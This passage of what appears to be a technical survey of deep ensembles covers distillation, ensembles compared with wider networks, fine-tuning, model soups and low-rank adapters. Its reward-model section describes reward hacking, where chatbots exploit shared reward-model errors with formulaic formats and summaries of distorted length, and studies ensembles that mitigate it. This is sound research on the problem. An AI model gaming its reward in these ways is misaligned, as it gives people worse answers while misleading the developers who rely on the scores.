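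The student could have matched the teacher perfectly, since it could have had the same weights. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 37.5% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher, but with 25% it ended in a different valley of the loss landscape and disagreed on many images.

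A student that matches its teacher poorly can still classify images accurately. It can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it, even when the teacher is a single network of the same design. If the teacher is right on 70% of images, a perfect copy is also right on 70%. A student that disagrees on 20% of images would be right on 72% if it corrected the teacher on 9%, made new mistakes on 7% and replaced one wrong answer with another on 4%.

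When the teacher is a much more accurate ensemble, matching it more closely usually helps the student, but not always. Stanton and colleagues trained ensembles on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students trained on the ensemble's predictions for those same images were more accurate than students trained on its predictions for the other half, but they matched the ensemble less closely and had worse calibration. A likely reason is that the ensemble was nearly always right about its own training images, so its predictions for them were close to the correct labels. Among students of ensembles, the student that matched its teacher most closely always had the best calibration, even when it was not the most accurate. Accuracy alone is a poor check on a student meant to inherit an ensemble's calibration.

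In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled single large language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest students' scores by up to about 10%, but here too, students that agreed more with their teachers did not generally score higher on mathematics or common-sense questions. The teacher's predictions still mattered. When the researchers added heavy random noise to one teacher's logits, its student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

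### The multi-view theory

In 2020, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed an explanation for why both ensembles and distillation improve accuracy. They assume that each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. A car has wheels, windows and headlights, and most photographs of cars show all three. A network learns one of these features, depending on its random starting weights. That feature soon classifies most training images correctly, so little error remains to make the network learn the others, and it memorises the few images that lack the feature. It then misclassifies new photographs that lack the feature. Networks with different starting weights learn different features, so an ensemble covers more of them.

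Distillation passes the members' features on to the student through the small probabilities they give to wrong classes. If a car's headlights look like a cat's eyes, members that recognise cats by their eyes will give "cat" some probability. To reproduce that probability, the student has to learn the eyes as a feature of cats, even if its own starting weights would have led it to learn the ears instead.

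Suppose every class has two features, each network learns one of them at random, and 20% of test images show only one. A single network fails on half of those images, for an error rate of 10%. An ensemble of two fails only when both networks learned the missing feature, which gives 5%, and an ensemble of ten has an error rate of 0.02%. The theory also covers self-distillation, where a student copies one teacher with the same architecture. The student learns both the feature its random initialization favours and the one its teacher learned, so it should match the 5% error rate of an ensemble of two.

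Allen-Zhu and Li proved results of this kind for a simple two-layer network on artificial data with the assumed structure. In theory, a student that had learned all of its teacher's features should be nearly as accurate as the ensemble, but the ImageNet student kept only 39% of the gain. This may be because training often fails to make the student match its teacher, even on the training images, as Stanton and colleagues found.

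### Two tests on language models

If self-distillation works like a small ensemble, it should add little to a large one, which already covers the features. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that it did add little in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), using language models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Their self-distilled models learned from text generated by an earlier model of the same design. Much of the same team reported in 2025 that a student could keep 83% of an ensemble's gain.

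They averaged growing numbers of models and extrapolated the loss to an infinitely large ensemble. This limit was 3.31 for ordinary models and 3.32 for self-distilled ones, although self-distillation did help ensembles of limited size. Training on rephrased copies of the web text lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so model size alone did not set the limit. However, a larger outside model rephrased the text and may have added information that was not in the original.

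Kim and colleagues take the result as support for the multi-view theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation. Self-distillation may smooth out some of the random variation between training runs, which a large ensemble averages away anyway. A more specific prediction of the theory is that one self-distilled model should do about as well as an ensemble of two ordinary models.

The other study is harder to explain. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained two teachers, with 360 million and 705 million parameters, on 10 million words of the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They averaged the teachers' logits and distilled them into a student with 58 million parameters. In one of their tests, the model reads a description of objects being moved between boxes and has to work out the final arrangement. Guessing scores 20%.

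| Training text | Student without distillation | Teachers' ensemble | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 26.1% | 25.2% | 37.1% |
| 37 million words | 22.2% | 23.9% | 21.8% |

With 10 million words of training text, the student beat its teachers' ensemble by 12 points. The lead was 6 points in a second run with another random seed, and also 6 when a teacher of a different design replaced the larger one. With 37 million words, the ensemble beat the student by 2 points.

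Under the multi-view theory, a student can beat a small ensemble because it adds features from its own random start to those of its teachers, which would make this student comparable to an ensemble of three. But the theory doesn't obviously explain why the lead disappears with more text, or why distillation can do harm. When Vaira and colleagues replaced the encyclopaedia with 10 million words of mostly short utterances and dialogue, distillation lowered the student's score on the same test from 23.1% to 14.8%, which is worse than guessing.

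The student also had information that the ensemble's predictions lacked, since half the weight in its training loss was on the actual next word. The test is also noisy. Without distillation, the encyclopaedia student scored 3 points higher than the dialogue student with one seed and 6 points lower with the other. Distillation had a much steadier effect on a test of grammar, where it raised the student's score by 1.3 to 1.9 points for both kinds and both amounts of text.

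## Ensembles compared with larger single networks, from 2020

Most of the evidence for deep ensembles comes from comparing them with one of their own members. But someone who can train five networks could instead train one larger network, which might be just as good and is simpler to run. How the two compare depends on what we hold fixed. We can match them on accuracy and ask whether the ensemble has better uncertainty estimates or copes better with distribution shift. We can match them on computation and ask which is more accurate. Or we can fix the training set, allow unlimited computation, and ask whether averaging can reach an accuracy that no single network can.

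### Disagreement at equal accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied image classifiers of many sizes. They gathered 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design. To make ensembles, they took five separately trained copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs, and averaged the predictions of four or five copies. Their shifted data were new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedures (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2), ImageNet photographs sorted into CIFAR-10's classes (CINIC-10), and synthetically damaged images.

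They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σp², which is zero when one class has all the probability. Like entropy, it splits an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, which here is the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have uncertainties of 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Their mean prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the remaining 0.08 is disagreement.

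Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain on them, and uncertain members tend to disagree more on any data. Many researchers had attributed the ensemble's lower confidence on shifted images to the disagreement. To account for the members' own uncertainty, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The extra disagreement almost disappeared, leaving a difference of about 1% in their main examples. Disagreement increased more for a few combinations of network and image damage, but with no consistent pattern.

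As a check, they ran the same comparison on a Gaussian process, which is simple enough for exact Bayesian averaging. Its variance did increase away from the training data, even at equal noise. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, so they advise caution in using disagreement among an ensemble's members to estimate it.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, reach a similar conclusion for a reviewer who can check only a tenth of a classifier's decisions. In their simulations of ensembles with 3 to 50 members, picking cases by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than picking them by the entropy of the average prediction. Their data were artificial, though, and entropy sometimes fails. When Ryabinin and colleagues gave French text to models that translate from English, entropy fell and only disagreement revealed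 the problem.

Abe and colleagues also asked whether an ensemble and a larger network improve predictions on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one network of the same depth and four times the width. The ensemble was 94.26% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the wide network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, they scored 86.10% and 86.26%. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

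Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score and are largest where that network did badly. However, pairs of single networks and pairs of ensembles with matched accuracy gave similar results, so the ensemble was not fixing a special set of mistakes. The wide network that matched the ensemble probably had about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width.

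### Effective robustness

Rohan Taori and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network's accuracy on familiar data usually predicts its accuracy on shifted data. They called any accuracy under shift beyond this prediction effective robustness. Suppose single networks that are 90% accurate on familiar images are 70% accurate on shifted ones, and those at 94% are 78% accurate. A network at 92% should then score about 74% on the shifted images. If it scores 77%, it has three points of effective robustness. An ensemble that raises accuracy from 92% to 94% on familiar images and from 74% to 78% on shifted ones has gained no effective robustness, because single networks at 94% also score 78%.

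Abe and colleagues found that error under shift follows the same trend for ensembles as for single networks. One straight line relating ImageNet error to ImageNetV2 error, fitted to 93 single networks and 274 ensembles, explained 99.5% of the variation in ImageNetV2 error. The trend also held for the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, for ensembles that mixed different network designs, and for dropout and MIMO. Much of the ensembles' lead in the 2019 comparison of methods on shifted data may therefore come from their higher accuracy in general.

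The case is weaker for calibration. A network's expected calibration error on familiar images was a poor guide to its calibration error on shifted ones, and on CIFAR-10.1 the ensembles were somewhat better calibrated than single networks with the same calibration error on familiar images. A squared version of the measure gave a clearer trend on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a straight line explained only 11% of the variation. Single networks can also depart from the accuracy trend on heavily damaged images, where Ovadia and colleagues had found the ensemble's clearest advantage in calibration.

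Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve performance, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

### When a vote removes many errors

A larger network is the natural alternative when an ensemble barely improves on its members. To predict when that happens, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, divide the rate at which two members disagree by their average error rate. They prove that, for K classes,

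ratio ≥ share of errors that the vote removes ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) · ratio − (3K − 4)/K

Suppose the members are wrong on 10% of inputs. If two members disagree on 4%, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.4, so a vote removes at most 40% of the errors and the error rate stays at 6% or more. If they disagree on 16%, the ratio is 1.6, and a vote is guaranteed to remove at least 60% of the errors with two classes but only 28% with ten. The upper limit on errors removed holds because a vote can correct a member only by differing from it, and members differ from the most popular answer no more often than they differ from one another.

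The theorem assumes that the ensemble is "competent". Roughly, this means that inputs on which a slight majority of members are wrong must not outnumber inputs on which a slight minority are wrong. This excludes cases such as three members that always make mistakes in pairs, where voting increases the error. The condition held in all the tests Theisen and colleagues ran.

They then varied the size of the member networks. For ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the ratio was high until the networks became large enough to fit every training example, and it could drop sharply after that. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 was made up of networks that fitted their training data perfectly. Ratios were also below 1 for 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from its own random start and fine-tuned on seven small tasks.

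Random forests are an exception. Their gain rises with tree size until the trees fit the training data perfectly, then stays constant. A tree stops splitting once it has no training errors left, so it cannot grow past that point as a neural network can.

### Why forcing disagreement can do harm

If large networks disagree too little, one possible remedy is to train them to disagree more. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members. They trained the members of each ensemble together and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement, which they measured in four ways.

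Rewarding disagreement among members improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, a moderate reward lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 71.10%, and a strong one to 70.16%. Penalising disagreement made 56% of the small-network ensembles worse, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty.

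This happens because large classifiers are right and confident about most inputs. Suppose four networks all give the right class a probability of 0.98, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.02. They can disagree more only if at least one of them lowers its probability. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.885 and the negative log-likelihood rises to 0.12. Another network would have to give the right class a probability of 1.36 to make up for this, but probabilities cannot exceed 1. When networks predict unrestricted numbers, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and large networks of this kind did benefit from a reward for disagreement in some tests.

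Most of the images on which the reward created extra disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. The reward would be harmless if it created disagreement only on images the ensemble was about to misclassify. Small networks also disagreed more mostly on images they would have classified correctly, but they make more mistakes and so have more to gain from disagreement.

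Combining different designs can also add diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles combined the most accurate networks, which made nearly identical predictions, whereas with random forests the best ensembles were the most diverse.

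### Theories of wide networks

Two theoretical papers help explain why widening a network and averaging several networks can have similar effects. Both study random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer of random units, called features. Training sets only the weights that combine these features into a numerical prediction.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study ensembles whose members each have more features than there are training examples, so each can fit the data exactly. All members train on the same data, and each uses the smallest weights that fit it. At every input, the average prediction of infinitely many such members then equals that of one model with infinitely many features. With finitely many members and features, the match is close but not exact. With 1,000 training examples,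 for instance, ten members with 2,000 features each should predict nearly the same values as one model with 20,000. The result also holds approximately when training includes a small penalty on large weights.

The theory also implies that the variance among members measures how far one of them is expected to be from the infinitely wide model. In general, this variance does not measure uncertainty due to limited data. This agrees with the finding that an ensemble and a wider network improve predictions on the same images.

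When members have fewer features than training examples, averaging them instead acts like a penalty on large weights and usually makes predictions more accurate, which is closer to what happens with bagged trees.

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, let the user choose the best penalty on large weights for each set-up. They divide a fixed total number of features equally among K members and write the expected error as

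bias² + variance/K

where both terms refer to one member and include the effect of its limited number of features. A larger K shrinks the second term, but it also leaves each member with fewer features. Ruben and colleagues prove that the best choice is always K = 1. The loss from splitting is small if each member still has more features than there are training examples. Their proof replaces the real features with Gaussian ones that have the same average similarities, an approximation that others have justified rigorously for a single model. Dern and colleagues avoid this assumption, because it would make the members' variance look like a proper measure of uncertainty.

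Neither theory covers networks that learn their features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, an ensemble helps because separately trained networks learn different features, which cannot happen if the features are fixed. But the limited evidence on trained networks agrees with the theorems. Ruben and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Nikhil Vyas and others found that adding networks helped little compared with making one wider. Dern and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 12,000 Californian house prices and found that the gap between a large ensemble and one very wide network shrank as the ensemble's members grew, though less sharply than with random features.

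In language-model pretraining, ensembles have reached a lower loss than larger single models trained on the same text. An ensemble can therefore beat the best single network even when the training set is fixed and computation is unlimited.

### Equal computation and cascades

The theorems compare models with the same number of features, but the computation a real network needs depends on its depth, width and image size. Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues reported in 2020 that an ensemble of smaller image classifiers could be more accurate than one large classifier and still need less arithmetic per prediction. The advantage grew with the size of the models. In the same year, Ekaterina Lobacheva and colleagues found that several medium-sized networks could beat one large network with the same total number of weights. Both results are consistent with diminishing returns from widening a network,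 so that beyond some size, using the same resources for a second network helps more. Separate networks can also train at the same time on separate machines.

A cascade makes an ensemble cheaper still by running later members only on doubtful inputs. The first network makes a prediction, and if its confidence is above a threshold, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it runs the next network, averages the two predictions and checks the confidence again. If the networks cost c₁ and c₂ per input and a share q of inputs goes on to the second, the average cost is

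c₁ + q·c₂

If two networks each use one unit of compute per input and the first passes 30% of inputs to the second, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 units, compared with 2 for the full ensemble. Training compute and memory use stay the same, and an input the first network is unsure about still takes two units. If distribution shift makes the first network unsure about 80% of inputs, the average rises to 1.8. The second network also can't correct the first one's confident mistakes, because those inputs aren't passed on.

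Xiaofang Wang and colleagues showed that cascades can be more accurate than larger single networks of the same family for the same amount of computation. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) adapts cascades to systems that must decide which predictions to accept and which to send to a person. Suppose a system accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. An ordinary cascade runs its second network on the inputs with the lowest confidence first, but most of those would go to a person anyway. The paper's method instead runs the second network only on inputs near the cut-off, such as those with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is most likely to change the decision.

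One study compared methods by the share of ImageNet photographs that a system could accept while keeping the error rate among them at 5%. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks, which ran the second network only on some photographs, accepted about as many as one larger EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the arithmetic. Running both networks on every photograph was also more efficient than using a larger network, but only at higher levels of computation.

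Xia and Bouganis compared models at equal computation and found that ensembles and cascades also gave more reliable improvements than larger networks in rejecting images from outside the known classes. This need not contradict the work on effective robustness, because Abe and colleagues had instead tested accuracy on shifted images of the same classes.

### Training members to learn different features

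In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Yunis tried to make networks diverse by having them learn different features of the same data, rather than by rewarding different predictions. The first test used pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Ordinary networks learn to use only the digit, which is easier to recognise, and an ensemble of them does the same.

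Yunis trained networks one after another and barred each from using the most important directions in its predecessors' weights. The early networks were nearly always wrong when the digits were swapped. Later networks relied heavily on the vehicle, which made them less accurate on ordinary test pictures because the vehicles are harder to tell apart than the digits.

In a larger test, Yunis trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The ten networks in each ensemble had about 110 million weights in total, and the wide network had 181 million.

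| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten from random starts | 29.8% |
| Ten, each barred from its predecessors' main weight directions | 30.4% |
| Ten, penalised for resembling their predecessors | 35.7% |

Barring weight directions hardly helped, probably because the networks could learn the same features in a different arrangement. The penalty in the last row works on the networks' internal signals instead, and discourages two networks from treating the same pairs of images as similar. The wide network's low score is partly due to the test, since ten networks give the linear classifier about two and a half times as many features as the wide network does. The number of features doesn't explain the gain from 29.8% to 35.7%, because both ensembles have ten networks of the same size.

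The same penalty failed on language models. Yunis trained six small transformers on simple stories and tested them as an ensemble on Simple English Wikipedia. When trained from random starts, the ensemble did better on Wikipedia than one network three times as wide, though slightly worse on the stories. That suggests effective robustness by Taori's definition, but the evidence is weak because the ensemble still predicted the Wikipedia text poorly. Its loss was 7.68, which, if measured in nats as is usual, is equivalent to guessing among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens.

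None of the methods for increasing diversity clearly improved on this figure. The penalty on internal signals gave losses of 7.69 to 7.72, and methods that rewarded different predictions or weighted difficult tokens more heavily gave losses of 7.65 to 7.69. These results were all within about the margin of error. Yunis suspects that the methods cannot distinguish useful new predictions from new mistakes, the same problem Abe and colleagues had found with image classifiers.

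## Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model, from 2020

Deep ensembles get most of their diversity from random starting weights, but people who build a classifier today usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they take a model that has already learned from a large and varied data set and continue training it on their own task. If all the members of an ensemble come from one pretrained model, they start with nearly the same weights. The runs differ only in the order of the training examples, the random values in any new layer (usually the last one, because the new task has its own classes) and any settings the practitioner chooses to vary. Pretraining each member separately would restore the random starting weights, but pretraining is usually the step that takes by far the most computation.

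### Fine-tuned networks stay close together

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They also trained the same architecture on each task from random weights. To test whether two networks lay in the same valley of the loss landscape, they blended their weights, for example by adding 90% of each weight in the first to 10% of the corresponding weight in the second. Accuracy stayed level across blends of two fine-tuned networks, and some blends did slightly better than either network. Blending two networks trained from scratch markedly reduced accuracy, even when both had started from the same random weights.

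The weights of the fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between two networks was 178 if they were fine-tuned and 822 if they were trained from scratch. On X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 compared with 255.

The counts reported by Neyshabur and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes. On X-rays, for all five diseases, a smaller share of each network's mistakes was unique to it when the networks were fine-tuned than when they were trained from scratch. For the first disease, the shares were about 13% and 18%. On clip art, the share was larger for fine-tuned networks, at 16% compared with 13%. The fine-tuned pair disagreed on fewer clip-art images in total, but mainly because both networks were much more accurate. Networks that are close in weight space therefore do not always share a larger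 proportion of their errors.

### Shared and separate pretraining

In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared ways of building ensembles for 19 image tasks with only 1,000 labelled examples each. They had 15 ResNet-50s pretrained from different random starts on a very large image collection, and 244 specialists, most of which they made by briefly training a general network on one part of that collection. For each task they usually fine-tuned 60 networks, then built an ensemble of up to 15 by repeatedly adding the network that most improved the average prediction.

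| Members | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 70.6% |
| One pretrained network, different random seeds | 74.9% |
| One pretrained network, different settings | 75.6% |
| Specialists | 76.4% |
| Separately pretrained networks | 76.5% |
| Separately pretrained networks and specialists | 76.8% |

Sharing one pretrained network still gave most of the gain. Part of the first increase may come from the training recipe, because the single network used an earlier one. The gap between 75.6% and 76.5% is probably the fairest measure of the loss from sharing, since Mustafa and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule for the separately pretrained networks.

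The specialists did almost as well as the separately pretrained networks, even though most of the specialists started from a general network. Ensemble members may therefore not need separate random starts if they train on different data before the final task. However, the method also picked specialists suited to each task, so some of their advantage may come from relevance rather than diversity. On shifted versions of ImageNet, an ensemble of specialists was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than an ensemble from one pretrained network with varied settings.

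Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, made a cleaner comparison, with five ResNet-50s in every ensemble. They used both pretraining on labelled images and self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Pretraining | Task | One shared start | StarSSE | Five separate starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
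| Labelled | CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| Labelled | Scenes | 62.23 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Self-supervised | Scenes | 65.77 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

The ensemble whose members were pretrained separately made 4% to 8% fewer errors than the one fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, a modest gain for four extra rounds of pretraining.

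Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to close the gap with snapshots. Large jumps in the learning rate took the network out of the valley, but the network overfitted the new task and lost the benefit of pretraining. Their variant, StarSSE, fine-tunes one network normally and then starts all the other members from that network, so none of them drifts far. It beat the ordinary shared-start ensemble in five of the six cases but never matched separate pretraining. On damaged images, it was less accurate than the shared-start ensemble.

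### Fine-tuned language models

The results on text are more mixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 test examples, though some of these arguably have the wrong label. These shared errors make up about a third of a typical model's mistakes, and voting could not correct them.

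McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that share words but differ in structure. For example, if the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these swaps of subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can therefore agree on familiar inputs but disagree widely on unfamiliar ones. The disagreement might serve as a warning, but a vote would probably not help much, because the models scored only 5% to 55% on the wider group of examples that includes these swaps, where guessing scores 50%.

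Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the weights of pairs of the same models. The loss stayed low when both models did well on the difficult pairs or both did badly, but it rose between a good model and a bad one. The models fell into two clusters, a larger one that was sensitive to sentence structure and a smaller one that mostly ignored word order. Models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases or judge grammar also formed clusters. So the single valley that Neyshabur and colleagues found for images is not a general rule.

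Some runs also differ simply because they are worse. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

That 2023 paper reports that the standard deviation of test error across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's variation was chance, due to the limited test set. After allowing for this, the paper estimates the standard deviation from real differences between runs at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Some of the diversity in an ensemble of the larger model would therefore come from members that performed badly.

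Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles on realistic shifts in data, including wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from other years and product reviews by new customers. They compared ordinary networks with approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout, SWAG and variational inference, testing nearly all of them both singly and in ensembles. On three image tasks, ensembles were generally more accurate and better calibrated than single models, even though all members started from the same pretrained network with only their last layers initialized differently.

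On two text tasks, ensembles of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference on the last layer alone gave the highest accuracy, and SWAG gave the least confident predictions. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members all reached the same solution because they started so close together. But the image networks also shared a starting point, so something about the text tasks or the transformer design must matter too. Separate pretraining might not have fixed the problem, since Theisen and colleagues found that separately pretrained BERTs also disagreed little relative to their error rate. The DistilBERT result may not apply to other language models.

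### Averaging weights instead of predictions

One advantage of a shared valley is that we can average the members' weights and run a single network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did this in *Model soups* with networks from separate fine-tuning runs, whereas stochastic weight averaging uses weights from different points in one run.

When networks have similar weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the networks' outputs, because a smooth function is almost straight over a short distance. Suppose a network has one weight w and its output is w². If two members have weights of 2 and 2.2, their outputs average 4.42, and a network with the average weight of 2.1 has an output of 4.41. If the weights are −2 and 2.2, the outputs still average 4.42, but the average weight of 0.1 gives an output of 0.01.

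Some fine-tuning settings give poor networks, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend a "greedy soup":

1. Fine-tune many networks with different settings and rank them by accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Go down the ranking and add each network to the average of the weights, but keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.

They fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet. The last column averages accuracy over five shifted test sets.

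| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted photographs (%) | Networks to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 | 1 |
| Average of all weights | 79.97 | 51.45 | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 1 |
| Average of all predictions | 81.19 | 50.77 | 72 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 | several |

Averaging predictions was better than averaging weights on ordinary photographs but worse on shifted ones. Both greedy methods were somewhat less accurate on shifted photographs than using every network, perhaps because they chose members by accuracy on ordinary photographs.

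Soups stop working when the networks' weights are too far apart. When networks were fine-tuned with high learning rates, an ensemble of two beat a soup of the same two. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that a soup of ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50s was no better on CIFAR-100 than one of the networks in it. A soup of StarSSE members matched their ensemble on clean images and clearly beat it on corrupted ones.

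### Reward models

Shared errors matter more when another system searches for them. To train a chatbot, developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and fine-tune a pretrained language model to predict those choices. This reward model then scores the chatbot's answers, and further training raises those scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the chatbot learns to produce it, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. Best-of-n sampling, where a program generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, can cause the same problem without further training.

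Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained model and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 1, while four give answer B a score of 0.5 and the fifth gives it 5. B ranks higher by the mean, 1.4 to 1. A ranks higher under the second rule because B's lowest score is 0.5. A also ranks higher under the third rule with λ = 0.5, because the variance of B's scores is 3.24, which reduces B's score to −0.22.

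Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a larger "gold" reward model, which also supplied the training labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a random quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

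Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising posts, writing factually accurate summaries and giving helpful replies.

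Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model might score a pair 1 and 3 while another scores it 101 and 103. Both have learned the same preference, but taking the lowest score would always select the first model's. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues first added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Using larger models did not close this gap. In line with these results, ensembles of separately pretrained models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles from a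 single pretraining run, and both did better than single reward models.

Reward models still shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. All the reward models in an ensemble made the same error, so it could not be detected from a low minimum score or a high variance among the scores.

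The two studies differ partly because they define a good answer differently. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it wrongly favours long answers, the experiment counts long answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and examined the answers themselves. Their reward models also shared training labels and a basic design, which new random seeds do not change.

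*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this reading with a theorem. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the resulting chatbot converges to one trained on their mean score. The ensemble reduces reward hacking if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the models share a bias, the chatbot converges to one trained on the biased score.

Full copies of the model may be unnecessary if ensemble members share most of their errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three complete reward models with one model that had three output layers. The two performed similarly, as measured by a larger gold model. Like the experiments by Coste and colleagues, this test could not reveal biases in the gold model.

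### Low-rank adapters

Five complete copies of a large language model often won't fit in memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned layer uses

W + B·A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Five members can share W and store only their own corrections.

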